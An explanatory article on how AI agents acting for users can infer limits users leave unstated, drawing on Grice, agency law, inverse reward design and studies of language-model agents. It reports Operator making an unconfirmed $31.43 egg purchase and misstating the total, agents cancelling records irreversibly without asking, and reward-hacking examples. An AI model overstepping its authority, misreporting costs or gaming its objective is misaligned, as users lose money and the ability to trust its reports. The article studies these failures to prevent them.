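# How delegated agents should infer constraints users hold but never state

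## Delegated agents and the limits users leave unsaid

A delegated agent is an AI system that can act for a person, for example by paying, booking, sending or deleting. That person is the user, or the principal in agency law. Users describe tasks in ordinary language, often in a single sentence, and leave out most of the limits on what the agent may do, such as how much it may spend or whom it may buy from. An agent with a credit card can spend the user's money if it guesses these limits wrong, whereas a chatbot that guesses wrong gives a poor answer. Researchers study how an agent can infer the missing limits and when it should stop and ask. They draw on contract economics, agency law and decision theory, and more recently on experiments with language-model agents.

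An early public case dates from February 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI released Operator, an agent that ran errands through its own web browser. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Fowler gave Operator an address and logins for grocery delivery services, which had Fowler's credit cards on file. It found a carton for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart instead. Fowler walked away from the computer, then learned from the credit card app that Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43: $13.19 for the eggs, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, $3 for priority and 25 cents for a bag.

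In its launch announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order, but Fowler got no such request. Operator had also missed some confirmations in OpenAI's tests. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the product, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, on a test set of 607 tasks. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was working on stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model and reported a confirmation rate of 94%, and 100% for the financial transactions in the test set (OpenAI, 2025).

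Reliable confirmation would have stopped the egg purchase, but an agent would still have to judge what the user would accept. Operator reported the total to Fowler as $19.68, which is $11.75 too low, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. Had it asked permission with that figure, Fowler would have been approving the wrong price. Confirmation also takes attention, and a user who has to approve every step has delegated very little. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted 6,623 Reddit complaints about agents' conduct. In 276 of them, an agent had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and in 81 it had asked when it should have proceeded. These counts are a poor guide to how often each problem happens, since people post about what annoys them most. When the same researchers showed concrete scenarios to 73 experienced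 users, the failures those users had met bore no relation to the Reddit ranking.

### What counts as an unstated limit

Suppose an office manager tells an agent with a company card, "Get us a replacement for the projector that just died." The card has a $5,000 limit, and the shared calendar, which the agent can read, lists a client presentation on Thursday. The agent finds three offers.

| Offer | Price | Seller | Arrives | Returns |
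|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,450 | usual supplier | Wednesday | yes |
| B | $540 | unknown marketplace seller | Wednesday | no, final sale |
| C | $480 | usual supplier | Friday | yes |

An unstated limit is a restriction that the user would insist on but has not expressed. Formal papers call it a constraint.

The words "would insist on" separate a limit from a preference, which is something the user would like more of but would trade away. A workable test is to ask what the user would accept in exchange for giving it up. The manager would rather pay less, but would presumably pay $970 more than the price of C to have a projector in time, so within this range a low price is a preference. If the presentation depends on the projector, having it by Thursday is a limit, because C would be useless even if it were free. The same attribute can be a limit in one situation and a preference in another.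 Price becomes a limit at some higher amount; at $4,900, the manager would object strongly even though the bank would clear the payment. Having the projector by Thursday becomes a preference if there is a spare in the next room.

A goal is what the task is for, and a limit restricts how the agent may achieve it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the instruction "Delete old documents to free up space". The goal is free space, and the limit is that the agent must not delete active projects or files without a backup. An agent that deleted the largest old files would reach the goal but destroy work that nobody can replace. The office manager's immediate goal is a working projector, and the further goal is a presentation that goes well. The Thursday limit follows from that second goal. A rule against unknown marketplace sellers, if the office has one, follows from neither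 goal, since it would apply equally to buying chairs.

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, similarly distinguishes a user's immediate desires and final goals from "background desiderata", implicit standards that the user might not mention even when spelling out those goals. For example, a programmer may not want the code switched to another language. But the category includes both limits and preferences, so an agent that has identified such a standard still has to find out which kind it is.

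The other half of the definition, "has not expressed", separates a limit from an ambiguous phrase. "Replacement" is ambiguous because it could mean the same model or anything that lights up the meeting-room wall, but no word in the manager's request means "returnable" on any reading. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this difference. It uses 48 tasks, each written in a complete version and six defective ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one scheduling task, the ambiguous version of the constraint forbade clearly secret material but described tools that opened protected profiles as resources for the job, while the version with the missing constraint dropped the ban. A missing limit is harder to notice than an ambiguous phrase because nothing in the request points to it. The work can still look finished, since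 agents given unclear or missing constraints mostly completed their tasks and broke the constraints in doing so.

In its reply to Fowler, OpenAI referred to ambiguous scenarios, which seems generous. "Find" does not mean "buy", though "have delivered" may hint at an order. Fowler did not state a maximum price.

Four kinds of limit matter most when an agent spends money. A budget limit caps what the agent may spend, including fees. A counterparty limit restricts which people or firms it may deal with. A timing limit sets a time or deadline for something to happen. A risk limit caps the size or likelihood of losses the agent may expose the user to. Offer C conflicts with a timing limit. Offer B may conflict with a counterparty limit and a risk limit, and offer A, which costs nearly three times as much as B, may conflict with a budget limit. So none of the three is certain to respect every limit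 the manager may have left unstated.

### Why users leave limits out

Economists and lawyers have spent decades studying a closely related problem, why people sign contracts that don't cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their explanations to AI and concludes that gaps in what designers specify are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Several of the explanations also apply to users who delegate errands, and they matter in practice because an agent should respond differently depending on why the user left a constraint unstated.

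Some limits go unsaid because the user takes them for granted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply an implied term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would walk straight into the vase. An agent should apply limits of this sort without asking. For example, it doesn't need to ask the manager whether the projector must run on the local mains voltage. But an agent may overestimate how much is common ground. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held urgent medical equipment. Users can make the same mistake. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people assume a fluent assistant can fill in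 missing goals on its own, and so give it badly specified problems.

Other limits concern cases the user never pictured. A contract for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday has no clause about a hurricane destroying the crop. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) treats it as unrealistic to expect users to anticipate every detail an assistant will need.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example from software. A shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the response was lost, so a plain retry would charge those customers twice. The owner would insist on one charge per order but doesn't know that following the instruction could violate that requirement.

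If the agent asked that owner "do you have any other requirements?", it would learn nothing. It has to look at the evidence and either respect the limit or report what it found. Liu and colleagues examined 100 sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later from the project itself. Software projects are unusually well documented, so that share may well be lower for requirements such as an office's attitude to marketplace sellers.

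A user may also know a limit but find it tedious to write down, especially since each term can require another. For example, "buy from the usual supplier" needs a clause for when the supplier is out of stock, and that clause needs another about who counts as an acceptable substitute. Jo and colleagues add that people tend to prefer quick action with immediate feedback to slow planning. The user has often given the answer before, in a purchasing policy or past orders, so the agent should look there first. If it finds nothing, it can ask a short, direct question that the user can answer in a few words.

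Finally, users have no view yet on some matters. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater, then asked them about each of ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could answer all ten questions directly. Examples led to a stated preference in 85% of the cases where participants had asked for them, and explanations in 75%. The study is small and counted any preference that a participant typed in, so it does not show that the new preferences were firm. It does show why a bare question can fail. The manager may not have an answer to "Do you need to be able to return it?" but would have something to decide about if the agent showed offers A and B side by side and explained that $910 more buys a known supplier and the right to return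 the item.

People may leave a matter open on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe contracting parties who expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. An agent that buys B settles the question before the manager can consider it. Jo and colleagues call this sort of failure premature execution, in which the system acts before the user has formed an intention.

Any of the four reasons could explain why the manager's message does not mention returns, and the agent cannot tell which from the message alone. It may decide an open question on the user's behalf because it assumes the answer is common ground, or ask a pointless question about something that already is. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out rules for how its models should behave, tells the assistant to reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask as appropriate.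 That is a sensible place to start, because it lets the agent ignore many silences. If A is the right purchase whether or not the manager cares about returns, the agent does not need to know why the manager did not mention them.

### Probability, value and planning

Most formal work on unstated limits uses a few tools from probability and planning. The projector example, with invented numbers, is enough to show how they work.

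Probability updating means revising a belief when evidence comes in. Say that of 100 offices asking for a new projector, 20 must have it by Thursday and 80 can wait. The calendar has a client presentation on Thursday in 18 of the 20 urgent offices and in 6 of the 80 others. An agent that sees such an entry can forget about the offices without one. That leaves 24, of which 18 are urgent, so the probability of a Thursday limit rises from 20% to 75%. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in symbols:

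P(limit | entry) = P(entry | limit) × P(limit) / P(entry) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.24 = 0.75

The 20% is the prior. The 75%, which takes the evidence into account, is the posterior.

Expected value weights each possible result by its probability and adds them up. Offer C saves $970 compared with A. If a ruined presentation would hurt the office as much as losing $3,000, C's expected loss is 0.75 × $3,000 = $2,250, and A is the better buy. Without the calendar, the expected loss would have been 0.2 × $3,000 = $600, and C would have been the better buy. C is better only when the probability of a ruined presentation is below 970/3,000, or about 32%.

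This sum treats a limit as a preference, because once a missed Thursday has a price, a large enough saving can outweigh it. The alternative is to rule out C, however cheap it is, once the agent is confident enough that the limit exists. Someone then has to decide how confident the agent must be.

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes. The true reward function captures what the user wants, and the proxy is what the user wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. If the agent reads the manager's request as "a projector, as cheaply as possible", the request becomes a proxy that ranks C first and leaves out the calendar.

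A Markov decision process arranges these pieces in time, using states (how things stand), actions (what the agent can do), transitions (the probability that an action in one state leads to another) and rewards (the score for each step). "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what came before. A policy specifies an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. In the projector case, the first state is an office with no projector and its money unspent. The agent can get most of the way back to that state by returning the projector if it bought A, but not if it bought B.

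Liu and colleagues keep the states, actions and transitions but replace the rewards with a list of requirements. The available actions include asking the user. Each requirement r scores 1 if the final state meets it and 0 if not, and the outcome is the product r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ. Failing any one requirement therefore makes the outcome zero, whatever else the final state offers, so the product represents what the user insists on. Preferences would be added instead, so that more of one could offset less of another. The agent buying the projector knows its state and its actions, and it can estimate the transitions from delivery dates and return policies. It does not know the full list of requirements, because the manager's sentence gives it only the first, that there be a projector.

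## What a request reveals about limits it does not mention

The manager's request doesn't mention price, seller or returns, and an agent can interpret that omission in two opposite ways. It could reason that the manager would have mentioned a spending cap, so perhaps there isn't one. Or it could reason that the manager was picturing an ordinary order from the usual supplier, so the omission doesn't show whether an unknown seller who refuses returns would be acceptable. The first inference comes from the philosophy of language and the second from robotics. They conflict less than they seem to, because both depend on what the manager had in mind when writing the request.

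### The argument that silence permits

The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the first systematic account of how people mean more than they say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks whether Barb is going to Paul's party and Barb answers, "I have to work." Alan understands that Barb isn't going, though she never says so. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature.

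Grice argued that hearers assume speakers are cooperating. A cooperative speaker contributes what the purpose of the conversation requires, which Grice set out in four maxims: be truthful, be as informative as required, be relevant and be clear. Alan can then work out that Barb means she isn't going to the party. Her answer would be irrelevant unless working ruled out the party, she knows that Alan can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him from drawing the conclusion.

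People also draw conclusions from what is left out. Grice imagined a teacher whose reference for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and attendance. The reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy, because the teacher would have praised the candidate's philosophy if he could.

The argument applies to the projector as follows. The manager wants the purchase to go well and knows that the agent has only the message to go on. A spending cap would matter to the purchase and takes three words to state. A cooperative manager who had a cap would have stated it, and this one didn't, so the agent may spend what it needs to. Grice defined implicature for statements, but the reasoning carries over easily enough to requests like the manager's. It is also useful in practice, because an agent that drew no conclusions from silence would have to ask about everything a request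 left out.

One problem is that the same reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion. The manager didn't write "under $1,000", but didn't write "price doesn't matter" either, and that phrase is just as short. If the first omission shows that there is no cap, the second shows that there is one. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, concludes only that a speaker who omits something lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. Any further inference depends on the likely reason for the omission. A nurse who tells a patient "You can come in now" leaves out "you have to" because it would sound pushy, not because coming in is optional. A manager might leave out a cap because typing it is a chore, or because nobody in the office would spend $1,450 without checking.

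Conversational implicatures can also be cancelled. A speaker can say "Some athletes smoke" and add "Indeed, all do", which removes the suggestion that some don't. So an agent should hold any conclusion from silence provisionally, and drop it when a purchasing policy or a later message suggests otherwise. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) examines whether instruction-following agents can selectively cancel an inference that has gone wrong. If a sale is final, the cancellation may come too late, because an agent that has already bought B can't recover the $540 when it learns that the office never buys from marketplace sellers.

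### Reading a written reward in its original setting

The designer of a robot faces a stricter form of the manager's problem, because a robot that takes its reward function literally gives no weight to anything the designer forgot. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for keeping off the grass. She never thought of lava, so when the robot comes to a patch of it, the reward function has no meaningful score for it and the robot may drive straight in. Someone applying the argument from silence would conclude that lava doesn't matter to Alice, because she would otherwise have penalised it.

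Their proposal is that the robot should treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence about the reward Alice wants, and interpret it in the setting Alice wrote it for. On Alice's lawns, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce exactly the same behaviour. Alice's having written one of them is therefore no evidence against the other. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their own true standard, in the world they are thinking about:

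P(proxy | true, training world) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward)

The left side is the probability that a designer who wants the true reward, and is thinking of the training world, would write this proxy. To find the expected true reward, the robot works out what it would do in the training world if it followed the proxy, then scores that behaviour by the true reward. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. If one proxy leads to behaviour worth 2 and another to behaviour worth 1, the designer is equally likely to write either when β = 0. The better one is about 2.7 times as likely when β = 1, and about 20 times as likely when β = 3. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get a probability, the robot divides the expression on the right by its sum over every proxy the designer might have written.

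Bayes' rule then turns the formula around and gives the posterior:

P(true | proxy, training world) ∝ P(proxy | true, training world) × P(true)

The projector case shows what happens to a feature the author never pictured. Say that the true reward for a purchase is

w₁ × price + w₂ × days late + w₃ × final sale,

where "final sale" is 1 if the seller refuses returns and 0 otherwise, and each w is a weight the agent doesn't know. The manager was picturing the usual supplier, who always takes returns. In that world "final sale" is 0 for every possible order, so w₃ is multiplied by 0 whatever the manager might have written. It drops out of the expected true reward, and out of the sum the agent divides by. The probability of the manager's message is then the same whether w₃ is zero or hugely negative, and Bayes' rule leaves the agent's belief about w₃ where it was. If the agent thought beforehand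 that 30% of managers would refuse a final sale, it should still think 30% after reading the message.

The result holds for any feature that is constant across the foreseen cases, including one that is absent from all of them. If every order the manager pictured carried the same delivery fee, the fee would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount and cancel. The result also assumes that the weights are independent in the prior. If offices that insist on prompt delivery also tend to insist on returns, a message that reveals the first will shift the agent's belief about the second.

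### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid where a simulated robot moves one square at a time toward a target. The training map, apart from the target, was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. One robot followed the proxy literally, while others inferred a posterior over the true reward and then planned cautiously. The researchers measured the share of runs in which a robot entered lava.

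In the easy versions, the robot had features that identified each type of terrain. The first version modelled a side effect. Lava had its own indicator, but training gave no evidence about how to weigh it. The second modelled reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the proxy without doing what the designer wants. The robot had two sensors that agreed everywhere in training, but on the test maps one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. Training could not show which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

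In the hidden-feature versions, the robot saw 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. The numbers were drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and no single number indicated lava. The simulated designer, who had forgotten that lava might exist, valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version, the designer turned these values into a reward by fitting a linear formula to 1,000 samples of those three terrains. In the other, the designer used a classifier that assigned every square to one of the three terrains, and gave the square that terrain's value.

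The inferring robots avoided the lava far better than the literal one in the easy versions, and they did about as well with the 50 raw numbers. So the method can protect a designer from a hazard that neither the designer nor the robot has a name for. The classifier version was much harder for every method. A classifier with only three terrain categories has to put lava in one of them, and it sometimes labeled lava as the target. An agent has much the same problem when its shopping tool returns only a price and a delivery date, because offer B then looks like a cheaper version of A.

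In the easy versions of these experiments, the researchers drew the proxy reward at random, and in the others they chose it themselves. Lavaland therefore shows that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but it does not test whether people write rewards, or requests, the way the formula assumes.

### What silence means depends on foresight

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present inverse reward design as a relative of Grice's theory, with the designer in the speaker's place. The two lines of reasoning lead to different conclusions about the projector only because they rest on different assumptions about what the manager was considering. John Stuart Mill had already stated this condition in 1867, in a passage that *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes. Someone who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker didn't see them all, because in that case "it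 is most likely that I should have said so". Mill added that the inference presupposes that the speaker knew whether those were all the children.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that 30 of every 100 managers have a spending cap below $1,450, and that a manager who has a cap and foresees a price that high mentions the cap 80% of the time.

Suppose 100 managers all foresaw the price, and 30 of them have a cap. If 24 of those 30 mention it, the other 6 stay silent, as do the 70 without a cap. Of the 76 silent managers, 6 have a cap, so silence lowers the probability of a cap from 30% to about 8%.

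If all 100 assumed that projectors cost about $500, none of them foresaw the price, so none mentions a cap, though 30 have one. The chance that a user who says nothing has a cap is still 30%, so silence is not evidence either way, as with the weight on final sales.

Suppose half of the 30 managers with a cap foresaw the price. Of those 15, 3 don't mention the cap. The 15 who didn't foresee the price don't mention their cap either, so 18 of the 88 silent managers have one, or about 20%.

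In the coin-toss case, 38 of the 88 silent managers (43%) foresaw the price, compared with 50% of all managers. Silence is therefore some evidence that the manager never thought about the price. *Modeling pragmatic inference* covers this kind of updating, in which a listener revises beliefs about the speaker's knowledge as well as about the world.

The 80% chance that the manager would mention the cap matters as much as the manager's foresight. A manager who finds the cap obvious or tedious to type may mention it only 20% of the time.

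| How often a manager with a cap mentions it, if the price was foreseen | Price foreseen | Coin toss | Price not foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 20% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% | 28% | 30% |

In the bottom row, the agent learns almost nothing from silence, even from a manager who knew the price. Silence is evidence of permission only if the user both foresaw the case and would have bothered to mention a limit.

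People do seem to reason roughly like this. In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) modeled a listener who uses Bayes' rule to infer from a speaker's words what the speaker has seen, then tested the model on 50 people recruited online. In one story, Laura's company receives three letters of a kind that almost always contain checks. Laura phones to say how many she has looked at and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided $100 in bets over how many letters contained checks. When Laura had looked at all three, they bet less on three than on two, since she would have said "all" if every letter had a check. They did not make that inference when she had looked at only one or two.

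Participants also tended to credit Laura with more knowledge than the story gave her. Even when she had looked at only one or two letters, they bet an average of $27 to $35 that she knew the exact number. The main analysis excluded trials in which they doubted that she lacked this knowledge. An agent that has just read three price quotes could easily make the same mistake and forget that the manager hasn't read them.

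In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) tested a case much like Grice's reference letter. They gave 95 undergraduates a fictional application from James, who wanted to study mathematics, and asked how strongly they favoured admitting him. The students all read a referee's remark that James was punctual and tried to look smart. When the remark came from the teacher who had taught him mathematics throughout his final school courses, their ratings fell. When it came from a tutor who met James once a term, the ratings did not reliably change. When the teacher had first praised his mathematical ability, the remark raised them. The researchers argue that a referee's silence about James's mathematics counts against him only if the referee would be less likely to stay silent about a good mathematician than about a bad one, and that a tutor who knows nothing of his mathematics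 would stay silent either way. The difference between teacher and tutor was in the predicted direction, but it was not large and was significant only on a one-sided test.

Listeners also consider how carefully a speaker chooses words. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners normally assumed that a speaker used an adjective to tell one object from another. They stopped assuming this when the speaker had mislabelled objects, kept giving redundant descriptions, and had been described by the experimenters as having a language impairment. Most users have no such impairment, but a request typed between meetings is not carefully worded either.

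Courts also have to decide whether a legislature meant to exclude a case it didn't mention, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Co.* (2003). Congress had told the Commissioner of Social Security to assign retired miners, before October 1, 1993, to coal companies that would pay for their health benefits. The Commissioner missed the date for some miners, and the companies argued that the late assignments were void. They noted that the statute allowed later corrections of wrong assignments but didn't mention late first ones. The majority replied that naming one case excludes another only if it is fair to suppose that Congress "considered the unnamed possibility and meant to say no to it". Congress had apparently never imagined the delay, so the majority inferred nothing from the omission and relied on the statute's purpose, which was to find a responsible company for as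 many retirees as possible.

Justice Scalia, dissenting, wrote that if a landowner lets someone cut Christmas trees "before December 15", the permission ends on December 15, and nobody needs to ask what the landowner would have wanted on the 16th. The same disagreement arises over offer B. Two people could agree that the manager never thought about final sales and still disagree about whether the agent may go by the manager's purpose or may do only what the instructions cover.

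### Planning for the worst plausible reading

Once it has a posterior, the agent still needs a rule for deciding what to buy. An agent that maximises expected value ignores how uncertain it is. It treats two limits alike if breaking them would do the same harm on average, even if breaking one is certain to be a nuisance and breaking the other has a small chance of being a disaster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used risk-averse planning instead. The robot draws a sample of possible true rewards from its posterior, scores each plan under every one, and chooses the plan whose worst score is highest.

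In the projector example, offer C is excluded because it arrives too late. Suppose a working projector on Thursday is worth $3,000 to the office, and the agent's sample contains two readings of the manager's wishes. One is that a final sale doesn't matter, and the other, which has a probability of 30%, is that a final sale is as bad as losing $1,500.

| | Final sale doesn't matter | Final sale costs $1,500 | Expected value | Worst case |
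|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | $1,550 | $1,550 | $1,550 | $1,550 |
| Offer B | $2,460 | $960 | $2,010 | $960 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that maximises expected value buys B. A risk-averse agent buys A, and in effect pays $910 to avoid breaking a limit that probably doesn't exist. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad the mistake would be and whether anyone could put it right.

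The method is awkward because worst cases need a reference point, and changing it can change what the agent buys. The table measures every option against buying nothing. Suppose the agent measures against B instead, so that B scores zero on both readings. A then scores −$910 on the first reading and +$590 on the second. A's worst score is −$910, so the agent buys B, even though neither the manager's wishes nor the offers have changed. Expected value doesn't have this problem, because changing the reference point shifts every option's average by the same amount.

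Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's starting state, its typical behaviour in training, and a kind of average over everything it could do. Using the starting state tends to keep the robot where it is when it is very unsure. Typical training behaviour worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training map for a familiar route to exist. For an office, the equivalent is to compare each offer with an ordinary order from the usual supplier. Buying nothing is hardly a neutral reference point when a client is coming on Thursday, though it is a more obvious choice.

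The paper also raises an objection to this approach. A robot that avoids whatever it can't evaluate will avoid lava, but it will also avoid a giant pot of gold. If the marketplace seller offered free installation on Thursday morning, a cautious agent that had never seen such an offer could find an interpretation of the request under which the offer was bad, perhaps because the office doesn't let strangers into the building. If the agent samples enough interpretations, it will find something wrong with every offer and buy nothing. The paper predicts that robots will have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

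### Where the assumptions strain

The robot in Lavaland knows exactly which world its designer had in mind, but an agent has to guess what its user had in mind. If it wrongly assumes that the manager had thought about marketplace sellers, it will treat the manager's silence about them as permission, but if it assumes that the manager had thought about almost nothing, it will learn almost nothing from the request.

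The agent also has to guess what else the manager might have written. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalises the formula to many kinds of human behaviour, including spoken instructions and switching a robot off, by treating each as a choice from a set of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan warn that the robot usually can't observe this set and that guessing it wrong can spoil the inference. A manager on the way to a meeting may have been choosing only between a one-line message and no message, without considering a full specification.

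A second assumption is that the prior includes the true reward, or something close to it. If it doesn't, no amount of evidence will lead the agent to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used rewards that are weighted sums of features, and noted that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum would express what the designer wanted. A language model has one advantage because it was trained on text about return policies and purchasing rules, so it can at least include them among the possibilities. A weighted sum also treats every limit as a preference, unlike the product of requirements that Liu and colleagues use.

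The assumption I would trust least in an office is that errors are random.

The formula treats a designer's mistakes as independent random errors, so each request that doesn't mention a limit counts as new evidence that there isn't one. If a manager foresees the price every time and would mention any cap 80% of the time, three requests in a row without a mention would cut the probability of a cap from 30% to about 0.3%. But if the manager never mentions the cap because it is in the purchasing policy, the agent learns no more from the third omission than from the first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their error model was simple, and planned to study systematic mistakes and test the model on people.

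### Language-model agents

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies these ideas to agents that take instructions in ordinary language, treating the user's prompt as the proxy and the user's intent as the true reward. The gap between them consists of requirements the user never stated, constraints the user assumed, and alternatives the user rejected without recording them. On this view, an agent that follows the prompt to the letter but violates the intent is hacking its reward. The paper cites a proof that any proxy can be exploited unless either the proxy or the true reward is constant, meaning that it scores everything alike. If the comparison holds, users can narrow the gap by writing better prompts but can't close it.

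*PragReST* (2026) trains language models to make Grice's kind of inference by reasoning counterfactually about what speakers leave unsaid, using problems the models generate themselves. This should help an agent understand hints and indirect requests. But it could also make the agent too quick to assume there is no cap because the manager would have mentioned one, unless the training also covers speakers who didn't know about a limit or didn't think of it.

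*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how agents handle a user's unspoken assumptions. A user who writes "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes there is only one. The researchers gave agents 16 requests of this type, each involving an irreversible action, and varied what the search tool returned when two records matched the name. They tested 36 earlier models and, in selected conditions, three of the newest: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

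| What the search returned | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| First of two matches, no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| First of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| First of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

A count of two shows that the user wrote the request for a different situation from the one the agent is in. The earlier agents often cancelled the reservation in front of them anyway. The newest models opened the second record every time and then never acted. But when nothing warned them of a second record, they acted almost as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can read differs between two situations, it must act equally often in both before it asks its first question. Better reasoning can't make up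 for a search tool that hides the second Sophia Silva, or for a listing that leaves out that B is a final sale.

The researchers also tested what happens when users state their assumptions. In a second set of tasks, a user asked for a step such as deactivating an account, and the record showed that the account still belonged to one project. The 27 earlier agents that acted reliably when there was no problem went ahead in 67% of runs if the user hadn't mentioned projects, and in 28% if the user had wrongly said that there were none. When the statement was true, it raised the share from 83% to 95%. So a stated assumption gave the agents something to check. But stating an assumption didn't always help. Adding "There is only one" to the requests with two matching records raised the share from 65% to 78% among the 18 agents in that comparison, even though the search had just counted two.

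These tasks concern facts about records, and a manager's attitude to final sales isn't in any record the agent can count. For such cases, *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) adopts a rule close to Scalia's, that missing context is not permission. Its system checks each action that would change a record before the agent carries it out. The system asks only for any missing information and doesn't treat the answer as approval, so a customer who gives a reason for a cancellation hasn't yet agreed to cancel. It then shows the customer the exact action and its consequences, and the customer's confirmation covers that action once, with no changes. Under this rule, a manager who replies "yes, we need it by Thursday" has ruled out offer C but has not yet agreed to spend $1,450 on offer A.

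## Past choices and existing arrangements as evidence of limits

Besides the manager's message, the agent can also learn from the office's purchase ledger and usual supplier, which both reflect what people have chosen and avoided. If the office has turned down final sales for years, the agent may be able to find that out without being told.

### A room with an unbroken vase

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argued in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that when a robot starts work in a place where people have been acting, "the state of the environment is already optimized for what humans want". In their example, Alice tells a household robot to go to the purple door and forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around that room herself, and many careless ways of crossing it would have broken the vase, so the intact vase suggests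 she has been avoiding it.

This evidence can build up quickly. Suppose four routes across the room are equally short and three of them go through the vase. Alice will leave the vase intact every time if she cares about it, but only one time in four on average if she doesn't. After one crossing, an intact vase is therefore four times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't. After two, it is 16 times as likely.

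The researchers' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, makes this inference for every feature of the room at once. The robot sees only the present state, s₀. It assumes that Alice has been acting for T steps and is mostly sensible, meaning that she nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest and picks almost at random between actions that serve her about equally well. Her reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and the robot has to find the weights, θ.

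It begins with a guess at θ and works out how Alice would behave if the guess were right. It then considers every past that could have led to the present state, and adds up their probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), summed over all pasts that end in s₀

A good θ makes the room's current state likely. To improve its guess, the robot works out how to change the weights to make each possible past more likely, then averages these changes, giving most influence to the pasts that best fit both s₀ and the current guess. It repeats this until the probability of s₀ stops rising. Finally, it adds the inferred weights to the reward for the task Alice set, because the inferred weights alone would mostly favour leaving the room as it is.

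Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with three others in small grid rooms. One followed the stated task literally. Another lost points for any change to the features it saw at the start, and the third lost points for losing access to states it could have reached by doing nothing.

| Room | Literal | Penalise change | Penalise lost options | Simulate the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
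| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, whole task stated | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, part of task stated | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

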